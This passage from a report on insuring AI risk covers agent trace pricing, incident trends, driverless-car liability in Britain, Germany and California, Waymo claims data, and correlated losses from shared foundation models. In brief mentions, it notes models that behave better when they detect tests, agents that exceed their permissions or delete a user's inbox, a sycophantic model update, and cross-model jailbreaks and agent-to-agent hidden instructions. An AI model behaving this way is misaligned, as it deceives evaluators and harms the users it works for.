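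No insurer has published evidence that customers with better AI test scores later have fewer losses. If high-scoring firms made claims at a rate of 2 percent a year and low-scoring firms at 4 percent, an insurer would need about 1,100 policy-years of data from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Many of the firms would be using different models by the time the insurer had collected that much data.

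Some frontier models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one test out of 10,000 but in one real task out of 1,000, a price based on the tests will be a tenth of what it should be. The problem is most serious for misconduct that a model could avoid when it detects a test. It probably matters less for errors caused by ignorance, since a chatbot that hasn't been given the right refund policy will tend to misstate it in either setting. Insurers could check for a gap by comparing test results with records of what the same system did in real use.

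### Pricing an agent from its actions

Insurers often measure a customer's exposure by its revenue, which is a poor guide to its use of AI. Of two companies with the same revenue, one might use a single agent to summarise documents while the other uses hundreds to issue refunds. Trout and colleagues therefore want model providers to share usage data with insurers, much as devices in commercial vehicles report how people drive. The data could include the number of requests, the tools an agent uses and whether the customer has switched off the provider's filters.

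Such records may still not explain a loss. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes an agent that deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta. Li notes that the audit trail was thin and that the agent's behaviour was not deterministic, so the same instruction can lead to different actions.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and price each job an agent does from its trace, the log of its actions. They call this trace-economic underwriting. Fixed rules first sort the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. The rules then score each action on five features:

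- whether anyone can undo it
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain it is
- how late in the job it comes
- how clearly a loss would be traceable to it

The first score multiplies the others, so an agent that only reads files creates no expected loss. The rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate what the insurer would pay:

Expected payment = chance of a claim × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × average loss within the policy

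Suppose a job has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500,000 loss. The policy has a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $300,000, the customer bears 10 percent of the insured amount, and the attribution score is 0.8. The loss above the retention is $450,000, which the limit reduces to $300,000. The expected payment is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000, or $2,160.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer, and on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, to which they assigned simulated customers and losses. In the simulated portfolio, a flat price for each AI product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. The flat price also caused the adverse selection described above, because low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and left.

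These results do not show that the method can predict real losses. The "losses" come from the same kind of rules that set the prices, so a method that uses the trace and the customer's details has a large built-in advantage over one that uses only the product's name. The price also reflects what the agent did on the job being priced, whereas an insurer normally sets its premium beforehand. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses.

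A more independent check gave weaker results. Xu and colleagues tested how well the trace score ranked 5,000 real coding runs by danger. It scored 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would rank a riskier run above a safer one about 64 percent of the time. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions did slightly better, at 0.676, but its output would be harder to explain to a customer or a claims adjuster.

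The method may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. On the real coding traces, having someone review only the jobs where the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. This meant reviewing 18.8 percent of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection required reviews of 51.3 percent. These results also rest on simulated losses. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because a general-purpose agent does not build up a comparable record.

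### Whether AI failures are becoming rarer

AIUC has tried to measure the overall trend with an index, described by Trout and colleagues, that compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. The index sets both quantities to 1 in 2023. The incident measure averages media reports in a public database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. The usage measure combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, with spending counted twice.

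By 2025, incidents had grown to 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 percent. When AIUC left out any one source of data, the ratio still fell by 69 to 89 percent.

Several biases could exaggerate the fall. As AI failures become routine, journalists may report a smaller share of them. Newer models process more text to answer the same question, which makes usage appear to grow faster. Google also puts AI into ordinary searches, which adds usage that has little to do with business agents. Other biases understate the fall. The companies' figures include harm they prevented, and better detection raises the count.

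The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12 percent. Trout and colleagues call their overall finding directional rather than definitive because it rests on three yearly data points.

Even if the index is right, it counts incidents without measuring their cost, so a fivefold rise in the average cost would cancel the whole improvement. The total number of incidents also nearly quadrupled. An insurer that bases premiums on its customers' revenue could therefore face many more claims without collecting much more money, which is a good reason to charge by usage instead.

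### What underwriters believe

Insurers without loss data can ask experts to estimate the risk, and this has sometimes worked. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated one in 20,000. A later review found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But those insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

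In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members to judge AI loss scenarios, which they chose from a list of 65 across ten classes of business. Underwriters gave 94 percent of the 144 responses. Fewer than 144 people may have taken part, because members could respond on more than one scenario. Only four scenarios received enough responses to report. The last column is inferred from the published percentages.

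| Scenario | Plausibility, out of 5 | Size of loss, out of 5 | Overall score, out of 25 | Approximate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 | 19 |
| An AI malfunction takes a company's systems down | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 | 8 |
| A self-driving car's error injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 | 11 |
| A product that AI designed or made needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 | 6 |

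The overall score is plausibility multiplied by size, where size is measured relative to the policy limit, not in dollars. With eight responses, one person's answer can move a result by 12.5 percentage points, so the small gap between the first two scenarios means little. An underwriter could use these answers to decide which risks to examine first, but not to set a premium.

In 45 percent of responses across all scenarios, underwriters rated customers' risk management as adequate in most cases. In another 37 percent they rated it as adequate to prevent a severe loss, and in 18 percent as inadequate. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked about different things, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without being ready for agents.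 The underwriters' confidence was also based mostly on opinion.

### Incident databases

Sharing incident records would help insurers more than a survey of their opinions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database, and cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists and their insurers studied past malpractice claims to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted those practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although the project was not the only cause.

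American law allows insurers to pool claims data, but many prefer to keep their data to themselves for a competitive advantage. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will be short-lived in AI because the data go out of date within months. Pooled data would also go out of date that fast, so a shared database would have to collect and release records quickly.

CSIS and Trout et al. both propose a voluntary database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. That system removes identifying details from reports and gives people who file them some protection from enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. Companies might report an AI agent's near misses if the reports could not be used against them.

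Companies are less likely to report their worst failures voluntarily, so both proposals also make reporting of severe incidents compulsory. CSIS would start with health care and critical infrastructure, and would protect the reports from public records requests and use in lawsuits. This would encourage companies to be candid, but could deprive injured people of evidence. CSIS says that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also favour compulsory data collection.

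Some laws already require companies to report AI incidents. According to CSIS, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect much of that information to stay with regulators. Neither law would give an insurer many records of ordinary mistakes such as an incorrect refund.

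Incident reports alone cannot give actuaries base rates, although CSIS expects actuaries to estimate them once enough reports accumulate. If a database receives 200 reports of faulty refund agents, the failure rate could be high or low depending on how many refunds the agents handled and how many failures went unreported. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost. To price the risk, insurers would need each record to include the model version and an estimate of the loss, and they would need usage figures for similar systems that did not fail.

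## Motor insurance for driverless vehicles

Insurers can find records of both driverless car crashes and the miles driven without a crash. No other kind of AI liability has as much loss data. Laws in several countries also already establish who pays when a driverless car injures someone.

### When the driver is software

Motor insurers base their prices mostly on the driver, using age, past accidents, home area and yearly mileage to help predict who will cause a crash. Hogan Lovells explains that traditional motor insurance covers damage that is the driver's fault, whereas an accident involving an automated vehicle is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle.

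If one company's software drives 20,000 cars, the insurer has one driver to assess instead of 20,000. At 50,000 miles per car each year, the fleet would cover about 2.7 million miles a day, more than most people drive in a lifetime. But a software update can make that driving record out of date. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that standard actuarial methods assume that risk is fairly stable, but each software release may change it abruptly.

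Experience in one city may also be a poor guide to risk in another. Jang built a pricing model from 648 crashes over about 116 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in four American metropolitan areas. Each area's own record had a credibility weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from other data. Jang proposes giving the most weight in that other data to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculates that an insurer would need data from about twelve cities to detect any benefit.

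Software also makes it harder for an injured person to claim compensation. If nobody was driving, the victim may have to prove that the software was defective, and the company that made it holds most of the evidence. Britain addresses this by making the insurer pay the victim first.

### How the British scheme works

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If such a car hits a cyclist whose injuries would justify £400,000 in damages, and a court finds the cyclist 25 percent to blame, the insurer pays £300,000.

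The person in the driver's seat can claim too, although ordinary compulsory motor insurance covers only harm to others. They lose this right if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. The policy can also exclude an insured person's injuries if they made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. In either case the insurer must still pay an outsider such as the cyclist, but it can recover the money from the insured person, as far as the policy allows.

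After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as another driver or, under product liability law, the vehicle's maker. The insurer can recover from the maker only if the maker would have been liable to the cyclist, so the insurer takes over the difficult job of proving a defect. If it expects to succeed half the time, the cyclist's accident costs it £150,000 on average, plus legal fees. It is uncertain whether software that a company sends to a car separately counts as a product under Britain's main product liability statute, which dates from 1987.

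Insurers also need to know whether the software or the person in the driver's seat was driving. According to the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, that person can claim for their injuries if the software was driving and caused the crash. If the person was driving, they pay the excess (the British term for a retention), may lose a no-claims discount, and usually cannot claim for their own injuries. The department expects vehicles to record when self-driving starts and stops, and to store sensor data from around the time of a collision. Two official law reform bodies recommended a legal duty to share such data with insurers, but the government was still discussing the details with insurers and manufacturers, including how to protect commercially sensitive information.

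The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds the safety regime. The government will authorise vehicles that drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle will have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. Journeys without anyone ready to take over will also need a licensed operator of good repute and sound finances. An insurer that wants to recover a payment will therefore have an identifiable company to pursue, though it must still prove that the company is liable.

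Little of this has been tried in practice. The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on a government list, so a pedestrian injured by an unlisted vehicle has to rely on ordinary liability law. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the list was empty. CMS, a law firm, expects full implementation of the 2024 Act, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. The government has brought passenger pilots forward under a separate permit scheme, according to Insurance Times, and Leggett (2026) reported that Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London in September.

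### Germany and California

German law needed less change, because a vehicle's keeper was already liable for injuries the vehicle caused, even without fault. Keepers must buy insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Since 2021, Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads, on approved routes and under a human technical supervisor, whose liability the keeper must also insure. When an automated system was driving, the law caps the keeper's no-fault liability for injuries in one accident at €10 million, twice the usual amount.

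California requires a company testing or deploying driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The state leaves liability mostly to the courts. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, and that Arkansas sets the lowest minimum, $750,000.

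| | Great Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays an injured pedestrian first | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The liable company or its insurer |
| What the pedestrian must prove | The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The vehicle's operation caused the injury | Usually negligence or a defect |
| Position in late 2026 | Awaiting full implementation | Law in force, but Waymo still needs approvals | Robotaxis carry paying passengers |

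The British and German systems pay victims sooner, but they make the insurer bear the cost when nobody can establish why the software failed. In California, the pedestrian bears that cost unless the company settles. A company may settle anyway to protect its reputation, so the difference in practice could be smaller than it appears in the table.

### What Waymo's claims record shows

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles. A larger one, by Di Lillo and colleagues in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers based its human benchmark on Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted for where Waymo operates.

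| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Claims expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Reduction against recent cars with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 90% |

The expected numbers are calculated from the percentages Jang reports. With only two injury claims, the estimated reduction is quite uncertain. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 percent range for the true reduction in injury claims is about 71 to 99 percent.

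Independent researchers have found a smaller reduction in crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies then had to report even very minor bumps, so the researchers read each account and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

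The two findings are compatible because liability claims depend on who was at fault, and Waymo's cars were rarely the ones that hit someone else. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. An insurer covering Waymo's liability gains most from the first reduction.

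Crash rates relative to human drivers also varied by city. According to the institute's summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two further limits. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and they often travelled empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The researchers also left freeway crashes out of the human figures, so the comparison is fair but does not extend to freeways. Empty cars distort the finding that injury crashes were 81 percent rarer more than they distort liability claims, because a driver who causes a crash generally cannot claim for their own injuries under their liability cover.

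These results can't be applied to other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo did so in enough detail. The larger claims study is also dated. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the study, and has since moved to newer software.

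American insurers want to know how much claims cost as well as how often they happen. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, wants credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warned that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. If claims were 90 percent rarer but juries awarded ten times as much per claim against a technology company as against a private driver, the total cost would be the same.

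### Policies for fleets, owners and miles

Robotaxi operators buy cover for a whole fleet. In September 2026 Waymo and Allianz Partners agreed to develop a programme for Europe, starting in Germany. It will include motor fleet, general liability and product liability insurance, as well as claims handling and vehicle recovery, according to *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026). Putting motor and product cover in one programme could avoid a dispute between two insurers over whether a driving error or a product defect caused a crash. The broker Marsh and the Lloyd's insurer Apollo ibott have a separate programme for Uber, which offers rides in other companies' driverless cars. Leung and colleagues include this programme among their 26 products.

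Some manufacturers insure their customers themselves. Tesla has sold motor insurance since 2019 and in several American states bases the price partly on data from the car. A manufacturer has data on how its software behaved before a crash, which an outside insurer may have to request. Insuring its own cars also means the manufacturer bears more of the cost of its mistakes. But if the insurer and the manufacturer belong to the same group, recovering a payment from the manufacturer only moves money within the group, so the insurer has little reason to establish publicly that the car was defective.

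Other policies charge different rates depending on whether a person or the car's software is driving. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla owners about 50 percent less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving system is on, according to PYMNTS. If the normal rate were 6 cents a mile, an owner who drove 10,000 miles a year, 6,000 of them with the system on, would pay $420 instead of $600.

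The Waymo studies do not support this discount, because Tesla's system for private owners requires a person to supervise it. Lemonade's own claims data might, but owners choose when to turn the system on. Suppose crashes are half as common per mile on highways as on city streets, and owners use the system only on highways. Miles with the system on would look 50 percent safer even if the system drove no better than the owner. Lemonade's price would still be right as long as owners kept the same habits. If the discount led them to use the system in city traffic too, the price would be too low.

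### A flaw that reaches the whole fleet

In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars misjudged where it would go. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo later recalled the software. Two human drivers might also have hit the truck, but in this case the fault was in software that all of Waymo's other cars in the city shared.

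The possible losses grow with the fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says Waymo hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At the claim rate in the Swiss Re study and 50,000 miles per car per year, that fleet would produce about 356 property damage claims a year, or roughly one a day. If a faulty update gave each car a 1 percent chance of crashing on the day it arrived, there would be about 200 crashes that day. This is a form of accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces many losses at once.

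Insurers could limit it by requiring operators to release updates in stages. If only 400 cars received the faulty update at first, about four would crash before the company could stop it. Staged release works less well for rare faults. A flaw that causes one crash in 10 million miles would take about six months, on average, to cause a crash among those 400 cars, but would cause one roughly every four days once the full fleet had the update.

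A limit on each accident does not cap the total cost of 200 separate crashes, so the definition of an accident also matters. The British Act caps the insurer's liability for property damage, but not for injuries, at currently £1.2 million for any one accident, and it defines an accident to include "two or more causally related accidents". If 200 crashes each caused £20,000 of property damage, the total would be £4 million. An insurer might argue that the faulty update made them a single accident, which would limit its liability to £1.2 million. The phrase more naturally describes a pile-up, where one collision causes the next, but no British court has had to decide this.

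A single crash can also stop a whole fleet. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber and Cruise, which General Motors then owned, each ended their driverless programmes after one notorious crash with a pedestrian. Liability insurance would compensate the injured person but would not cover the company's lost business.

### What happens to motor premiums

If driverless cars remain safer, insurers will collect less money for motor liability. LawAI expects that traditional car insurance may decline. In *Liability and Safety*, Allianz expects fewer accidents to help keep premiums affordable despite expensive repairs, and finds that driver assistance in ordinary cars already makes liability claims less frequent.

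Suppose an insurer pays an average of $700 a year per car in liability claims. If software cut the number of claims by 90 percent, the cost would fall to $70. If the average claim also tripled in cost, because more victims sued a large company over a defective product, the total would be $210. Insurers would still collect less than a third as much as before to cover these claims, though their income from insuring cars against theft, hail and damage would not fall in the same way.

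The buyer would also change, from a household to a fleet operator. At $70 per car, an operator with 20,000 cars would expect $1.4 million in claims a year. Waymo, which raised $5 billion in October 2026, could easily pay that itself and buy insurance only for very large losses. Households rarely have this choice. Insurers would then exchange many small, predictable premiums for a few contracts whose results depended on rare disasters.

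The British scheme would slow this shift, because it keeps the victim's claim with the motor insurer even when the software is at fault. The motor insurer's costs fall only if it recovers money from the manufacturer, whose insurer then charges more for product liability cover. The amount of premium that moves from motor to product liability policies will depend on how often motor insurers can prove a defect.

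## Correlated losses from shared foundation models

A flaw in a foundation model can affect thousands of unrelated businesses, each with its own policy, so an insurer that covers many of them could face years' worth of claims at once. A software flaw in a robotaxi fleet can also affect every car, but those cars all belong to one company.

### Why pooling depends on independence

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. How far the actual total strays from that depends on how closely the losses are related. If each policy's loss has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, then for n policies:

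Variance of total losses = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here σ is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. The table assumes that the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations and that its owners want a 10 percent return on that capital.

| | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $223 million |
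| Capital | $30 million | $668 million |
| Cost of capital per policy | $300 | $6,700 |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,300 | $16,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the premium by about 60 percent, although expected claims stay the same. Expanding to 1 million policies cuts an insurer's standard deviation per policy from about $1,000 to $100 if losses are independent, but leaves it at about $22,000 if the correlation is 0.05.

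*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, derives a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model. Adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. The paper's figures are illustrative, so they do not show how high that floor is.

Even a standard deviation that accounts for correlation can make a portfolio look safer than it is. The two portfolios below both have expected losses of $100 million, a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of $223 million.

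| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shared failure | Once in 74 years | Once in about 2,000 years |
| Policies with a claim when it happens | 20% | All |
| Cost of the shared failure | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss that the insurer exceeds once in 200 years | About $2 billion | About $120 million |

The $668 million of capital would not cover the losses from a shared failure in either portfolio. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, so the insurer with portfolio B could satisfy them with little more capital than if its losses were independent. To tell the portfolios apart, the insurer would need to know how often a shared failure happens and how many customers it affects, which a correlation figure doesn't show.

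### How one cause reaches many policies

One update to a model can change the behaviour of every product built on it. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun reinforcing some users' delusions. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change that had unwanted effects. If a similar update made a model too willing to approve refunds, many retailers would start losing money in the same week. Retiring a model also affects many businesses at once, because they must all move to a replacement they may have tested less thoroughly.

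An outage stops work instead of producing bad work. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models the loss from the length of the outage, the time before a backup starts, and the time the customer needs to recover. Suppose an outage stops a retailer's ordering system for three days, at a cost of $100,000 a day, and full recovery takes two more days. Without a backup, the retailer loses $300,000 during the outage and another $100,000 during recovery, as its daily losses fall steadily to zero. If a backup starts after one day and handles 60 percent of the work, the total falls from $400,000 to $220,000. In a mass outage, the provider's downtime is the same for every customer, so a long outage is expensive across the insurer's whole portfolio.

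Model developers can also depend on the same cloud providers. Trout and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 percent of the cloud computing behind AI agents. Competing models could fail together if they run in the same data centres.

Attackers can reuse a method that works on many systems. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat the safeguards of several models, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. Shared tools create a similar risk. For example, one vulnerability affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customers' data. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers found most such weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale, and frequent updates limit how long they last.

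Agents can also create a shared loss by reacting to one another. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring back. The damage was slight, but a similar feedback loop among purchasing agents reacting to one another's orders could cost more. Trout and colleagues think at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full time.

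A court ruling can lead to many claims even if no AI system fails. If an appeals court ruled that employers were liable for a common method of screening job applicants, thousands of employers could face claims over past decisions, whichever model they had used. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to a crisis in American liability insurance in the 1980s.

### How much customers depend on the same models

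Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of deployments, but elsewhere they apply the same figure to the narrower market for business access to models through APIs. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, found similar concentration in business use in mid-2025, with 32 percent for Anthropic, 25 percent for OpenAI and 20 percent for Google.

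Many businesses use models from more than one developer. The venture capital firm a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 percent used both. But a company might use one model for programming and the other for customer service, with neither ready to replace the other.

Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. This should reduce losses from a short outage at one company. In a long outage, thousands of customers could switch at once and overload the remaining providers. A backup can also share the original's weakness. When a data centre of the cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost their backups because these were stored in the same building as the originals.

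Looking at a customer's suppliers may not show an insurer which foundation models the customer depends on. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that two vendors can build on the same model, so switching between them may leave the exposure unchanged. Insurers can also share a dependency if they use the same model to assess risks, and an error in it could lead several of them to underprice the same kind of customer.

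### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spreading customers across developers helps most if the developers' models fail on different tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even separately built models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one dataset and 42 percent on another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models made more similar errors, so models may not become more diverse as they improve.

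The overlap was greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can mislead otherwise dissimilar models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models agrees on a wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI and Anthropic models share confident errors, but one of its comparisons used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

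How often models fail together matters more to an insurer than whether they give the same wrong answer. In the Colombian test, the best single model scored 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so another model often had the answer when the best one didn't. It was hard to know which model to trust, since a majority vote among 15 models scored only 84.3 percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that reliance on one algorithm need not be a disaster and that combining models can improve results, but simple voting did not improve them here.

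These tests measure weaknesses that models already share, so they reveal little about a new defect that one developer introduces in an update. Using models from several developers should protect an insurer better against bad updates and outages than against widespread misconceptions or attacks that work on every model.

### Hurricanes, cloud outages and CrowdStrike

The closest large precedent is a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The update grounded planes and closed businesses around the world. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with insurers paying 10 to 20 percent. Gorelick (2024) likewise reported that most of the damage would be uninsured.

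Estimates of the worldwide insured loss were also modest. Verisk's claims unit expected at least $250 million, according to Carrier Management (2024). The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) estimated $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk modelling company CyberCube $400 million to $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter's range leaves out claims on CrowdStrike's own insurance, which explains part of the difference. Cyber policies typically pay for lost income only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, so companies that recovered quickly could claim little.

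CyberCube put the loss from the CrowdStrike outage at 3 to 10 percent of the world's yearly cyber premiums. That could have been the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, but it was far below the extreme scenarios that insurers model. A year later, *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, in Insurance Insider US, reported that industry sources considered the financial effect negligible but called the outage a "close call".

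| Event | What starts it | What limits the insured loss | Size of insured losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | A storm that insurers can track and measure | The storm's path and strength | Natural catastrophes of all kinds average $171 billion a year, according to Verisk |
| Cloud outage | A fault, accident or attack at a provider | Waiting periods, backups and the length of the outage | Few catastrophes so far, but European supervisors treat it as a key stress scenario |
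| CrowdStrike | One faulty software update | Waiting periods and quick recovery | From at least $250 million to $1.5 billion |
| Flaw in a foundation model | An update, a hidden defect or an attack | Policy limits and how soon someone notices | No major loss yet |

Even the highest CrowdStrike estimate equals only about three days of average insured losses from natural catastrophes. Other failures at shared suppliers have also tended to produce many small claims. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports data from the broker Willis in which ransomware attacks that came through a vendor made up 42 percent of notifications but only 5 percent of costs. On average, each cost about a fourteenth as much as a direct attack. In S&P Global (2025), a CyberCube analyst described the claims from an attack on the airport software MUSE as small to mid-sized and spread across dozens of insurers.

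Leung and colleagues nonetheless consider foundation-model concentration a new insurance problem. Unlike a hurricane, a model failure has no trigger outside the insured businesses and no obvious measure of severity such as wind speed, and it reaches all the model's users at once. They conclude that losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one customer but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that affected many customers.

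Part of this argument applies equally to the CrowdStrike outage, which also had no outside trigger and reached many customers at once. Policy limits also cap the loss. If 10,000 AI policies each have a $1 million limit, the insurer can pay at most $10 billion in damages under them, although silent cover and defence costs could add to that.

The stronger argument that shared models pose a new kind of risk is that a model can keep running while it gives wrong answers. CrowdStrike's customers saw their computers crash, but an accounting firm might rely on a model's faulty tax advice for months before a client complained. Fixing the model would not cancel claims over its past mistakes, and the waiting periods that kept CrowdStrike claims low do not apply to liability claims.

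Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be "low or manageable through exclusions" today, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young. They expect it to rise quickly as businesses depend more on a few providers and give agents more important work. Willis's finding that AI was not yet a separate driver of cyber claims supports their assessment of today's risk. But an exclusion makes the risk manageable for the insurer by leaving it with the customer. It also protects the insurer only on policies that contain it, and most exposure to agents is probably still in silent cover.

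### What insurers can do, and what it costs

Some insurers already exclude large outages at upstream model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend also excluding losses from hallucinations (false answers) and systemic defects that originate in the foundation model. This would control accumulation, but it could remove much of the cover that AI policies offer, since Armilla and AIUC advertise cover for false answers. The customer often could not recover the loss from the developer either, because the developer's contract caps its liability.

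Such an exclusion is also hard to enforce. To show that the model caused a false answer, a claims adjuster might have to run the same prompt without the customer's added software, then check the customer's instructions, training data and document search. If the model makes the mistake once in 1,000 attempts, the adjuster would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the developer has retired the model, the test might be impossible. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to require detailed logs before relying on the exclusion.

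Aggregation clauses determine whether related claims count as one. Suppose a policy has a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $2 million per claim, with a yearly limit of $10 million, and one false answer leads to $10 million of claims.

| Claims | Insurer pays if each counts separately | Insurer pays if all count as one |
|---|---|---|
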